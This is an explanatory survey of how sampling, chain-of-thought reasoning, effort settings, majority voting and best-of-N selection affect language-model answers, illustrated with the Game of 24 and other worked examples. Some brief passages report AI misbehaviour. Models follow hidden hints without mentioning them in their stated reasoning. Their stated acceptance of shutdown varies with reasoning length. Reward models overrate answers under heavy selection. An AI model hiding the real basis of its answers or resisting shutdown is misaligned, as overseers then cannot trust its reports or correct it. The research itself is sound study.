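# Sampling, Tree Search and Self-Critique in Language Models: When They Improve Answers

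## What the procedures are and what they are compared with

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation. If the prompt contains a question, the continuation is usually an answer. Most people ask once and read the answer. That answer, produced with no further sampling, search or revision, is the single-shot answer, and it is the baseline for judging more elaborate procedures.

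You can have a model write out its reasoning before it answers, or have it answer twenty times and keep one answer. You can also have it build a solution piece by piece, discarding the pieces that look hopeless, or show it its own answer and ask what is wrong with it. None of these procedures involves retraining the model, and all of them take more computation than asking once. Since the same model writes the first answer and the later ones, an improvement has to come either from something the first answer lacked, such as a worked-out intermediate result, a test report or somebody else's objection, or from picking well among answers the model could already write. Without one of these, the final answer may differ from the first, but there is no reason to think it is better.

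### Sampling and temperature

A model writes in tokens, which Hugging Face's *What is model evaluation about?* describes as small units of text, anything from a single character up to a word, each with its own number. At every step the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the probability of drawing it is

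$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the model picks the most probable token more often. At 2, they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so it picks the other two more often. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the most probable token every time, which practitioners call greedy decoding.

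Greedy decoding should return the same text on every run, and it often does. But Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, warns against relying on this, because the way a server batches requests, the numerical routines it uses and its reuse of stored computations can all change the output. At ordinary temperatures, the model samples one of many possible answers, so answers are expected to vary between runs. One wrong answer therefore doesn't show whether the model usually gets the question wrong or just happened to this time.

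### One question, five treatments

One small puzzle is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses this example, and the correct steps below come from that paper. The wrong answers are invented.

**A single-shot answer.** The model replies to the puzzle at once with an expression, such as (13 − 9) × 10 − 4, which equals 36. It had to choose the opening bracket and the first number before writing out any of the arithmetic.

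In **chain-of-thought** prompting, the model still makes one attempt, but it writes out its reasoning before the answer. To make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, it might write that 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10; that 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6; and that 4 × 6 = 24. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including these steps, so later steps can build on earlier results, including wrong ones.

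**Several candidates and a choice.** The same request goes to the model five times, at a temperature above zero, and five complete answers come back:

- (13 − 9) × 10 − 4, which makes 36
- (13 − 10) × 9 − 4, which makes 23
- (10 − 4) × (13 − 9), which makes 24
- 13 + 10 + 9 − 4, which makes 28
- (13 − 9) × (10 − 4), which makes 24

Two of the candidates are correct, but something still has to identify them. A few lines of code would do this by evaluating each expression. A majority vote over the raw text would not, because the two correct candidates have their factors in a different order and would get one vote each. Voting suits questions whose answer is a single number or a letter from a list.

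**A tree of partial answers.** Here the model proposes several first steps and judges them before going further. The step 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10, which looks workable. The step 10 × 13 = 130 leaves 4, 9 and 130, which looks far too big, so the procedure drops it. From 4, 4 and 10 the model proposes both 4 × 10 = 40, leaving 4 and 40, and 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6. The first branch, where the single-shot answer failed, can't reach 24. The second reaches it with 4 × 6. Unlike drawing whole candidates, this procedure doesn't complete solutions that have already failed. But it depends on how well the model judges partial solutions, because it drops a good branch if the model mistakenly judges it "impossible". Yao and colleagues treat the other four methods as special cases of the tree, with limited depth or breadth.

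**A critique followed by a revision.** The model receives the puzzle with its first answer, (13 − 9) × 10 − 4, and a request to find faults. It writes that the expression makes 36 and that 4 should be subtracted from 10 before multiplying. Given this criticism and asked to revise, it produces the correct answer, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). But the same request for faults could follow a correct answer, and the model may well report one that isn't there. Anyone running such a loop therefore needs to measure both the recovery rate, which is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, and the harm rate, the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong.

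### Having a right answer and picking it

The five candidates include a correct solution, but that doesn't help a user who receives the one that makes 23. Evaluators therefore distinguish pass@1, the chance that one attempt is correct, from pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the standard way to estimate it (they write k where others write N). For each question, draw $n$ answers, at least as many as $k$, and count the $c$ correct ones. Then

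$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all the questions. The fraction is the chance that a random handful of $k$ answers contains no correct one. With two correct answers among the five above, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.4)², gives 0.64, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. The measure climbs fast: with 50 correct answers in 200 draws, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.95.

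Chen and colleagues note that pass@N measures the best of N samples as picked by an oracle that knows the tests in advance. Users have no such oracle, so a high pass@N is a reason for buyers to be wary. The selection gap is the difference between pass@N and the accuracy of the answer actually chosen from the N candidates. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) lists this selection problem as one of two bottlenecks for drawing many answers, along with the time it takes to generate them.

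The usual tool for choosing among answers is a verifier, a model or program that scores an answer or accepts or rejects it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for best-of-N, in which a verifier scores every candidate and the highest-scoring one is chosen. A critic is a model, prompted or trained, that describes faults in words. A verifier might output "Score: 0.2", while a critic might write "this makes 36". One model can do both, though skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) separate four tasks: judging whether an answer has a flaw, describing the flaw, judging whether that description is valid and helpful, and rewriting the answer. They also distinguish rewriting an answer using a critique from simply asking for a better version, which is a useful control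 for testing whether the critique helped.

### Where a correction comes from

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) separates intrinsic self-correction from external feedback, the distinction that matters most for revision. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without new outside information. In the paper's version, the model answers, reviews its answer, and then answers the original question again with the review in its context. External feedback is information the model did not produce, such as a test result, a tool output, a grading criterion, a person's comment or another model's critique.

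Huang and colleagues also ask why a model that can correct its answer unaided did not give the right answer to begin with. Part of the reason may be that checking is sometimes easier than answering. In the four-number puzzle, seeing that an expression makes 36, not 24, is much easier than finding one that makes 24. When checking is no easier than answering, for instance because the model never learned the relevant fact, it is hard to see how a second look could help.

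External feedback can be very small and easy to miss. Yao and colleagues include a refinement baseline for the same number puzzle, in which the model reflects on its mistakes and tries again only if its answer is wrong. The experimenters use their knowledge of the correct result to decide whether it tries again, so each round gives the model one bit of information it did not have, namely whether its answer was right. A reader who mistakes this procedure for unaided self-correction will misjudge what it can do on a question whose answer nobody knows.

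### Accuracy, nuance and reliability

Accuracy is the simplest thing a procedure might improve, because each answer is either right or wrong. In the Game of 24, for example, an answer is right if it combines the four given numbers to make 24.

Many questions have no such test. An open-ended answer is nuanced if it covers the considerations, distinctions and qualifications that matter. An answer can lack nuance without containing a glaring falsehood. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a model summarises the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the answer is criticised for not mentioning that the kingdom is in a video game. To score nuance, graders can write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, uses rubrics that physicians designed and gives partial credit. Adding qualifications that do not bear on the question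 makes an answer longer but not more nuanced.

A reliable system gives answers of the same quality on repeated runs, and its confidence matches its accuracy. METR (2024), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gives the example of a system that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on six runs of one ten-point task, and treats such a spread as a warning sign. A system that scored 3, 4, 3, 3, 4 and 3 would have the same average, but most people would much rather depend on it. How much consistency users need depends on the use. Verma distinguishes identical text, stable task results and stable overall statistics, and few users need identical text. Statisticians call the match between confidence and accuracy calibration. If a well-calibrated system attaches 80 percent confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct.

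A procedure can meet one of these aims and fail another. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is consistent, and a revision that adds three sensible caveats may also add a false one.

### Elicitation, and why one model earns several scores

People who test AI systems call all of this elicitation, which means any way of prompting or running a fixed model so that it shows more of what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists among its techniques choosing the best of several candidates, using software that guides a model through repeated refinement, and having groups of model instances criticise one another. The institute worries about underestimating models, because a score from asking once doesn't measure what a determined misuser could get by asking a thousand times with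 better tools.

METR therefore aims for a score that reflects what a plausible amount of further effort could get out of a model, and sorts failures with that in mind. Some failures are spurious, as when faulty software cuts off half the instructions or a model submits an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left. Others are real, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky concept. Trade-offs fall in between. For example, a model can check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens before it finishes. METR offers these categories as informed guesses, which seems right because it is often a matter of judgement whether a failure reflects a fault in the set-up or a limit of the model.

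So one model can have several different valid scores. Verma traces some of the variation to mechanical causes. A cap on output length can stop the model before it reaches its answer, and the program that extracts the final answer can pick up the wrong number. Other differences come from how the test is designed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) varies the total number of tokens and lets a model submit repeatedly. In one condition the model is told only that its answer has been saved, and in another it is told whether the answer was correct. Only the second condition supplies external feedback, but a careless writer could report either result as "the model's score". *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) studies scaffolds, the software that surrounds a model, on a benchmark of assistant tasks. It argues more generally that published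 scores conflate what a model can do with what its scaffold lets it do.

### Origins, and a baseline that has moved

The modern versions of these procedures appeared within about a year and a half. In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues) put a few worked examples, with their intermediate steps, before the question so that the model would continue in the same style. In March, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues) sampled many such chains and took a majority vote over their final answers. In June, Saunders and colleagues presented models trained to write critiques, chiefly to help human evaluators notice flaws they would otherwise miss. In March 2023, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues) had a single model draft, comment and redraft until it met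 a stopping condition, and *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao and colleagues) came out in May. Some of the ideas are much older. Yao and colleagues trace theirs to Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who began studying problem solving as a search through partial solutions in the 1950s.

The single-shot answer has changed since then. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought, often with checks and restarts, before it answers. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to produce this behaviour, in which developers run a search, keep the good lines of reasoning and train the model on them, so that the model learns to do some of the deliberation itself. A single response from such a model may therefore already include a rejected first attempt, a check and a correction. McFadyen and colleagues ran all six models in their main experiment with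 this kind of reasoning, allowing up to 16,000 tokens of it in each call.

That is still a single-shot answer, since it is one reply to one request, but it is a much harder baseline to beat than the (13 − 9) × 10 − 4 of a model that answers at once. A gain measured in 2023 over an immediate reply may shrink or vanish when the model checks its work within the single attempt. The reasoning also uses tokens, even when the final answer is one line long, and Verma recommends counting reasoning tokens separately from answer tokens wherever the output format permits. Without that count, a comparison can treat two single attempts as equivalent even when one used far more reasoning.

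## Letting the model reason before it answers

A language model runs its input through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. If the reply opens with the answer, the model has to do all the calculation in a single run. Writing out its reasoning first gives it more runs. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes this as extending computation beyond the model's layers. A model that writes 100 tokens before its answer has gone through its layers 101 times by the time it produces the answer's first token. The written reasoning also stores intermediate results for later steps, as it did in the four-number puzzle.

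A word problem from *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows both effects. Someone has 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water and pours it into 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water, but spills one litre of the orange drink on the way. How much water is in the remaining 24 litres?

$$10-1=9,\qquad \tfrac{2}{3}\times 9=6,\qquad \tfrac{3}{5}\times 15=9,\qquad 6+9=15$$

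Each step is easy, but the final sum needs both products, and the first product needs the subtraction. Mathstral, a small model tuned for mathematics, wrote out its steps and answered 15. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model of similar size, started with "16 liters", worked through the same products, got 15, then continued and returned to 16. It gave its first answer before doing any reasoning, and that wrong answer stayed in the context while it generated the rest. Prompting a model to answer first and explain second makes this failure more likely.

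### Where the gains are

Wei and colleagues used worked examples in 2022, and Kojima and colleagues soon replaced them with the phrase "Let's think step by step". Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that the early experiments found gains on arithmetic, symbolic and commonsense tasks. These gains made it seem that reasoning first helps with nearly any question that takes some thought.

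Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tested that belief and found it mostly wrong. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with an immediate answer, which gave 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Average performance across those three categories rose from 45.5 to 56.9. On all other tasks it rose from 56.1 to 56.8, which Sprague and colleagues do not count as an improvement because chain of thought also uses more computation.

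They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but there was almost no gain on commonsense and reading-comprehension questions. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, as much as 95 percent of the gain came from cases with an equals sign in the question or in the model's output.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. A model first turned each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. The researchers then compared three ways of getting an answer from the plan: the model answered immediately, the model worked through the plan step by step, or an external program ran it. Most of the improvement came from working through the plan, and little came from having one. The external program usually did better still. So chain of thought mainly helps a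 model carry out steps and keep track of the results, which ordinary software often does better.

The evidence that reasoning first makes prose more nuanced is weaker. On a benchmark of free-form answers, Sprague and colleagues had models plan each response before writing it. The responses improved mildly, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, which saw the responses but not the plans. A stronger judge might have detected a larger improvement.

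### From a prompt to an effort setting

Most of these gains came from prompting models that would otherwise have answered at once, but newer models often reason without being asked. Pushkin and colleagues measured how much "Let's think step by step" still helps on GSM8K. It raised Llama 3.1 8B from 67.3 to 81.4 percent, but Mathstral only from 83.8 to 86.1 and Qwen2.5 7B from 88.6 to 90.9. Worked examples from the dataset, the original 2022 method, lowered Mathstral's score to at most 74.2 percent. They suspect that imitating the style and format of the examples distracts the model from the problem. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) also reports little benefit from chain-of-thought prompts, because small models now tend to break problems into steps anyway. The phrase should matter even less for reasoning models, though this is an inference, since none of the three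 models Pushkin and colleagues tested is a reasoning model in the sense used here.

Users of reasoning models typically choose an effort level, such as low, high or xhigh. Levels with the same name are not comparable across providers. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, note that some developers train models with length penalties, while others cut the reasoning off when it reaches a set limit.

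The table below gives measurements from three different kinds of task. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), models pick a word's meaning in a given sentence. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) sets 85 visual problems, many of which involve counting. The last row comes from Sun and colleagues' tests on Terminal-Bench, where a model works as an agent, calling tools over many turns to complete tasks on the command line.

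| Task | Model | Lower effort (%) | Higher effort (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | GPT-5 Nano | 77.0 | 84.3 | *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* |
| Word meanings | GPT-5.5 | 95.0 | 95.6 | *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* |
| Word meanings | Grok 4.3 | 93.1 | 92.9 | *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* |
| Visual problems | GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 10.6 | *An Exam for Active Observers* |
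| Command line | GPT-5.6-sol | 85.4 | 82.0 | Sun and colleagues |

Grok's loss of 0.2 points is too small to mean much. GPT-5 Nano gained the most on word meanings, where it started well behind the other two. GPT-5.5's gain on the visual problems was slightly larger, but it still got about nine in ten wrong, and each item cost nearly a hundred times as much. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 did not make it more accurate. *An Exam for Active Observers* attributes the failures to models not extracting the right evidence from the image, which a longer chain of text doesn't fix.

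The last row doesn't show that, between high and xhigh effort, GPT-5.6-sol solved five new tasks and failed eight that it had solved before. It attempted each task only once per setting, and when Sun and colleagues repeated runs on another benchmark, such losses occurred about as often as chance would predict. We therefore can't conclude that extra effort made those eight tasks harder. Still, a user can't assume that one run at the top setting will solve everything a lower-effort run would have solved.

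The findings on cost are firmer. On tasks that a model solved at every effort level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6-sol on software repairs, the average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Switching reasoning off doesn't reliably save money for agents. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6-luna cost 4.58 times as much without reasoning as at low effort, and made an average of 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

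Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort on those repairs came from finding the correct fix in the project history rather than from reasoning. GPT-5.6-sol looked up the fix in 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 percent at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3 to 59.1 percent. Finding such information is useful when the user's own project also contains it, but otherwise the benchmark result is misleading.

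### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to make accuracy fall as reasoning gets longer. The simplest task is to count the fruits when you have an apple and an orange, but the prompt also includes up to five irrelevant statements about, say, probabilities. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 percent right with long reasoning. It often reached the simple answer in its reasoning and then went back to the irrelevant numbers.

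In a variant, the question resembles a famous paradox. One prompt mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and started doing the mathematics. Adding irrelevant statements raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 on this variant, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

A more realistic task was to predict students' grades from data about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on weaker predictors such as sleep and stress. Showing it 8 or 16 other students with their actual grades gave it evidence about which predictors matter and largely corrected the shift.

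Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways: they asked for more or less reasoning, or they sampled five answers to the same prompt and ranked them by length. The largest drop, DeepSeek R1's fall from 70 to 30 percent with five distractors, appeared only in the ranked set-up. There, the errors may have caused the extra length, rather than the other way round. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that wrong answers often come with longer chains in general. The set-up that asked for more reasoning gives better evidence, and its results are more mixed. On logic-grid puzzles, for instance, Claude Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered as its reasoning grew. Standard arithmetic benchmarks showed no such decline.

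Reasoning length can also change what a model says about itself. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed acceptance in 60 percent of answers with short reasoning and 47 percent with long reasoning, while o3's rate rose slightly, from 72 to 76 percent. Safety test results at one effort level may therefore not hold at another.

Accuracy also declines somewhat on less contrived tasks. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) estimates accuracy at successive points along a chain by asking the model for an answer at each one. Across six models, between 41 and 74 percent of the reasoning came after accuracy had peaked, and final accuracy was 5.6 to 13.4 points below the peak. Stopping early would probably recover less than that, because finding the peak requires knowing the correct answers, and noise inflates the highest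 point on the curve. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which chains grew mostly through self-revision, with the word "Wait" appearing more and more often.

Researchers use the term "overthinking" for reasoning that continues after it stops being useful, and it is common on easy questions. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) finds that models reason at length on simple factual questions with numerical answers, but four of five models gain no accuracy from it. Models also use about 42 more tokens for each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question. In some of the paper's examples, the model finds the right answer early and then reasons its way to a wrong one. Overthinking can also make a cheap model expensive to run. In *OckBench* (2025), the small Qwen3.5-9B averages 116,200 tokens and scores 21.5 percent, while a far larger model from the same family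 averages 26,200 tokens and scores 67.5 percent.

Missing facts are a different problem. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without letting them look anything up. More reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy and often produced more false answers, largely because the models attempted questions they would otherwise have declined. Some chains built invented details around an early mistake. Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning only processes what a fixed model already has, so it can't add information about the true answer. If $A$ is the true answer, $M$ the model with its prompt and $Y$ whatever it writes, then the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, obeys

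$$I(A;Y)\le I(A;M)$$

The same limit applies to the drinks problem, but there the prompt already determines the answer, so the model can work it out by reasoning. If neither the model nor the prompt contains a date, the model can produce it only by luck, however long it reasons.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought is not always an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers put a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. Models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning.

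Du and colleagues go further and measure how much each step matters. They stop a chain just before a step, let the model finish it 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. They do the same just after the step, and the difference is the step's importance:

$$\text{importance}=P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{with the step})-P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{before it})$$

In one geometry solution, two self-checks were worded almost identically, but one changed nothing, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52 to 94 percent.

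They also repeated the hint experiment with a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 100 stories about personal conflicts. The hint favoured a verdict that most human readers had rejected. The model gave that verdict for 37 percent of the stories without the hint and 95 percent with it. The share of responses containing at least one step that noticeably shifted the outcome fell from 58 percent without the hint to 15 percent with it. Most of the hinted responses still contained a page of deliberation, but the verdict hardly depended on it.

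Du and colleagues acknowledge that this measure gives a necessary calculation a score of zero if the model would have done it anyway, so a low score doesn't mean that a step is unnecessary. They also cite work suggesting that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A chain of reasoning that carries out a long calculation therefore deserves more trust as an explanation than one that gives reasons for a verdict.

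When Du and colleagues asked other models to read a chain of reasoning and pick out the steps that mattered, even the best scored far below the limit set by measurement noise. Training critic models for this task helped mainly with wrong answers. Of the 0.5 percent of steps these critics ranked highest, 55 to 60 percent actually mattered in wrong answers, compared with 8 to 16 percent in right ones.

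A critic can check whether two-thirds of 9 is 6 regardless of whether that line affected the answer. Checking the steps is most of what matters in a proof, where the written argument is the product. But the critic can't tell from the text alone whether the answer depended on a given line, and the user's stated opinion may be the reason for the answer even if the chain never mentions it. Removing the opinion from the prompt and asking again is a much better test of this than reading the chain more closely.

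### When to buy more reasoning

The best way to fix a wrong answer depends on what the answer lacked. If the prompt contains everything needed and the model slipped in a long deduction, a higher effort level is a sensible choice. If a program can do the calculation, it will usually do it better than the model, and if a fact is missing, the model needs a source. If the prompt is full of irrelevant material, Gema's results suggest cutting it before raising the effort level.

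*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation helps when it produces varied, relevant attempts and there is a reliable way to judge them, and that longer reasoning does not improve answers by itself. A single chain of reasoning offers little variety, and Hariri and colleagues point out that it can recover from an early misconception only if the model revises it. When repeated runs go wrong in different ways, several shorter attempts and a vote may be a better use of computation.

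When Sun and colleagues let models choose their own effort level from the task description, the results were not consistently better than a random allocation. Starting at the lowest level and retrying at the highest only if a correctness check failed worked better. Compared with always using top effort, this method raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0 to 88.6 percent and cut the cost by 17.4 percent. The higher success rate is not surprising, since the model gets a second attempt when the first fails the check. The saving is not guaranteed, as four of the eight models cost more on that benchmark with this method than without it.

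The ladder also depends on a check that can detect wrong answers, such as a good set of software tests. Without one, the best guide is to test a sample of one's own questions at two or three effort levels, running each question several times at each level. The trial should count the questions that the model gets wrong only at the higher level as well as those it gets right only there, and it should time the answers. In one of Sun and colleagues' comparisons, waiting made up more than 80 percent of the total cost when the user's time was priced at the average American wage.

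## Drawing many answers and choosing one

There are three common ways to get one answer from several candidates. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, keeps the most frequent answer, and best-of-N selection keeps the one that a verifier scores highest. In aggregation, a model reads several candidates and writes a new answer from them.

### Taking a vote

Wang and colleagues illustrate voting with a question about a 60-mile bicycle trip. The rider stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled attempts reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other put the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Voting relies on correct lines of reasoning tending to reach the same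 answer while mistakes lead to different ones.

Voting over 40 samples per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with five or ten samples, which usually bring most of the gain. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for that attempt made almost no difference, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong attempts.

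The arithmetic is easy to follow for a question with two possible answers and five independent attempts. If each attempt is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$\binom{5}{3}p^3(1-p)^2+\binom{5}{4}p^4(1-p)+p^5$$

At $p = 0.6$ the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.683.

| Chance that one attempt is right (%) | Majority of five is right (%) | At least one of five is right (%) | Selection gap (points) |
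|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 68.3 | 99.0 | 30.7 |
| 40 | 31.7 | 92.2 | 60.5 |

Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. If a test has two possible answers per question, and the model is right 60 percent of the time on half the questions and 40 percent of the time on the other half, the average score is 50 percent with or without voting. As the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

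In the second row, at least one of the five attempts is right 92.2 percent of the time, but the majority answer is right only 31.7 percent of the time. Some of this selection gap comes from lucky guesses. Five coin tosses would include a right answer to a two-option question 96.9 percent of the time, so a high pass@5 on such a question is no evidence of ability. Pass@5 is more informative on tasks where guessing rarely works. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) cites leaderboard figures from Terminal-Bench 4, a newer version of the command-line benchmark, where going from pass@1 to pass@5 adds 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. These gains are the most that selecting among five attempts could add.

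### When the wrong answers agree

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with well under half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, give the example of a pool of 20 stored answers, eight of them correct. A program draws nine at random and takes a vote. If all 12 wrong answers are the same, the vote is right 20.5 percent of the time. If they are all different, it is right 97.8 percent of the time. In both cases the nine include at least one correct answer 99.9 percent of the time, so the selection gap is 79 points in the first case and 2 points in the second.

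These cases look the same in a log that records only whether each answer was right, and such a log generally isn't enough to work out whether 17 votes would beat nine. Gui and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a count of each distinct answer, so that a program can compute the exact accuracy of a vote of any size.

In practice, wrong answers often agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model had the right answer for 98.4 percent of the questions. The paper attributes the vote's lower score to the shared errors. Giving weak models the same vote as the strongest one probably lowered it too.

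A single model can have the same problem. Its samples are drawn independently, but they all rely on the same knowledge and often on the same reading of the question. Suppose a model is given questions with two options each. It reads 70 percent of them properly and gets those right on 80 percent of attempts, but it tends to misread the other 30 percent and gets those right on only 20 percent of attempts. Its average accuracy is 62 percent. If it had a 62 percent chance on every question, enough votes would bring its accuracy close to 100 percent. But voting can't take this model past 70 percent, because more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win on the questions it tends to misread.

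*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. With unlimited voters, the error rate of a majority vote is the chance that some shared circumstance pushes individual accuracy below one half. If shared circumstances move accuracy around but never push it that low, voting still converges on the truth, only more slowly. The paper also converts correlation into an effective number of voters. If the correlation between any two voters is $\gamma$, then $n$ of them produce a vote share as steady as that of

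$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

independent voters. At a correlation of 0.2, five voters are worth 2.8 and a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number is worth more than five. The formula follows from the variance of the vote share, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also derives. It measures how steady the vote is, and a steady vote can be steadily wrong.

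Correlated errors can also be a reason to change the voting rule. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of shared errors to votes from 28 language models on four tasks, then uses it to set how many votes a decision should require. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A panel that approves software changes might need more than a simple majority if a bad approval is much worse than a needless rejection.

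Correlated errors can also narrow the selection gap. If five attempts at the 40 percent question always agreed with one another, the vote and pass@5 would both be 40 percent, leaving no gap. A small gap may therefore mean that the candidates are nearly identical and that a better method of choosing among them would barely help.

### Best-of-N and imperfect scorers

Best-of-N also works for essays and programs, where exact matches are too rare for a vote. The scorer is often a reward model, which developers train on pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. But every scorer overrates some answers, and the more candidates you draw, the more likely the scorer is to badly overrate one of them.

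Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used these to pick the best of $n$ answers. As $n$ grew, the chosen answer's true score rose and then fell, while the small model's score for it kept rising. The true score followed

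$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log n-\tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the output away from the model's ordinary answers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer. The peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, for example, the best $n$ would be about 147, and drawing more candidates after that would make the result worse. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then tested it up to 60,000.

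Random noise in the scorer doesn't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the score is real, so true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. A fall requires some other kind of error, such as systematically overrating certain bad answers that only turn up in a large sample.

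Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeat the set-up with newer models and a 70-billion-parameter stand-in for the truth. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the scorer's training data and $K$ is the square of Gao's $d$. Whichever quantity is smaller sets the limit, so drawing more candidates stops paying once the scorer's training data is the bottleneck. Buying more data is slow going too. Raising $M$ from a thousand to a million doubles its logarithm, which raises the limit by only about 41 percent.

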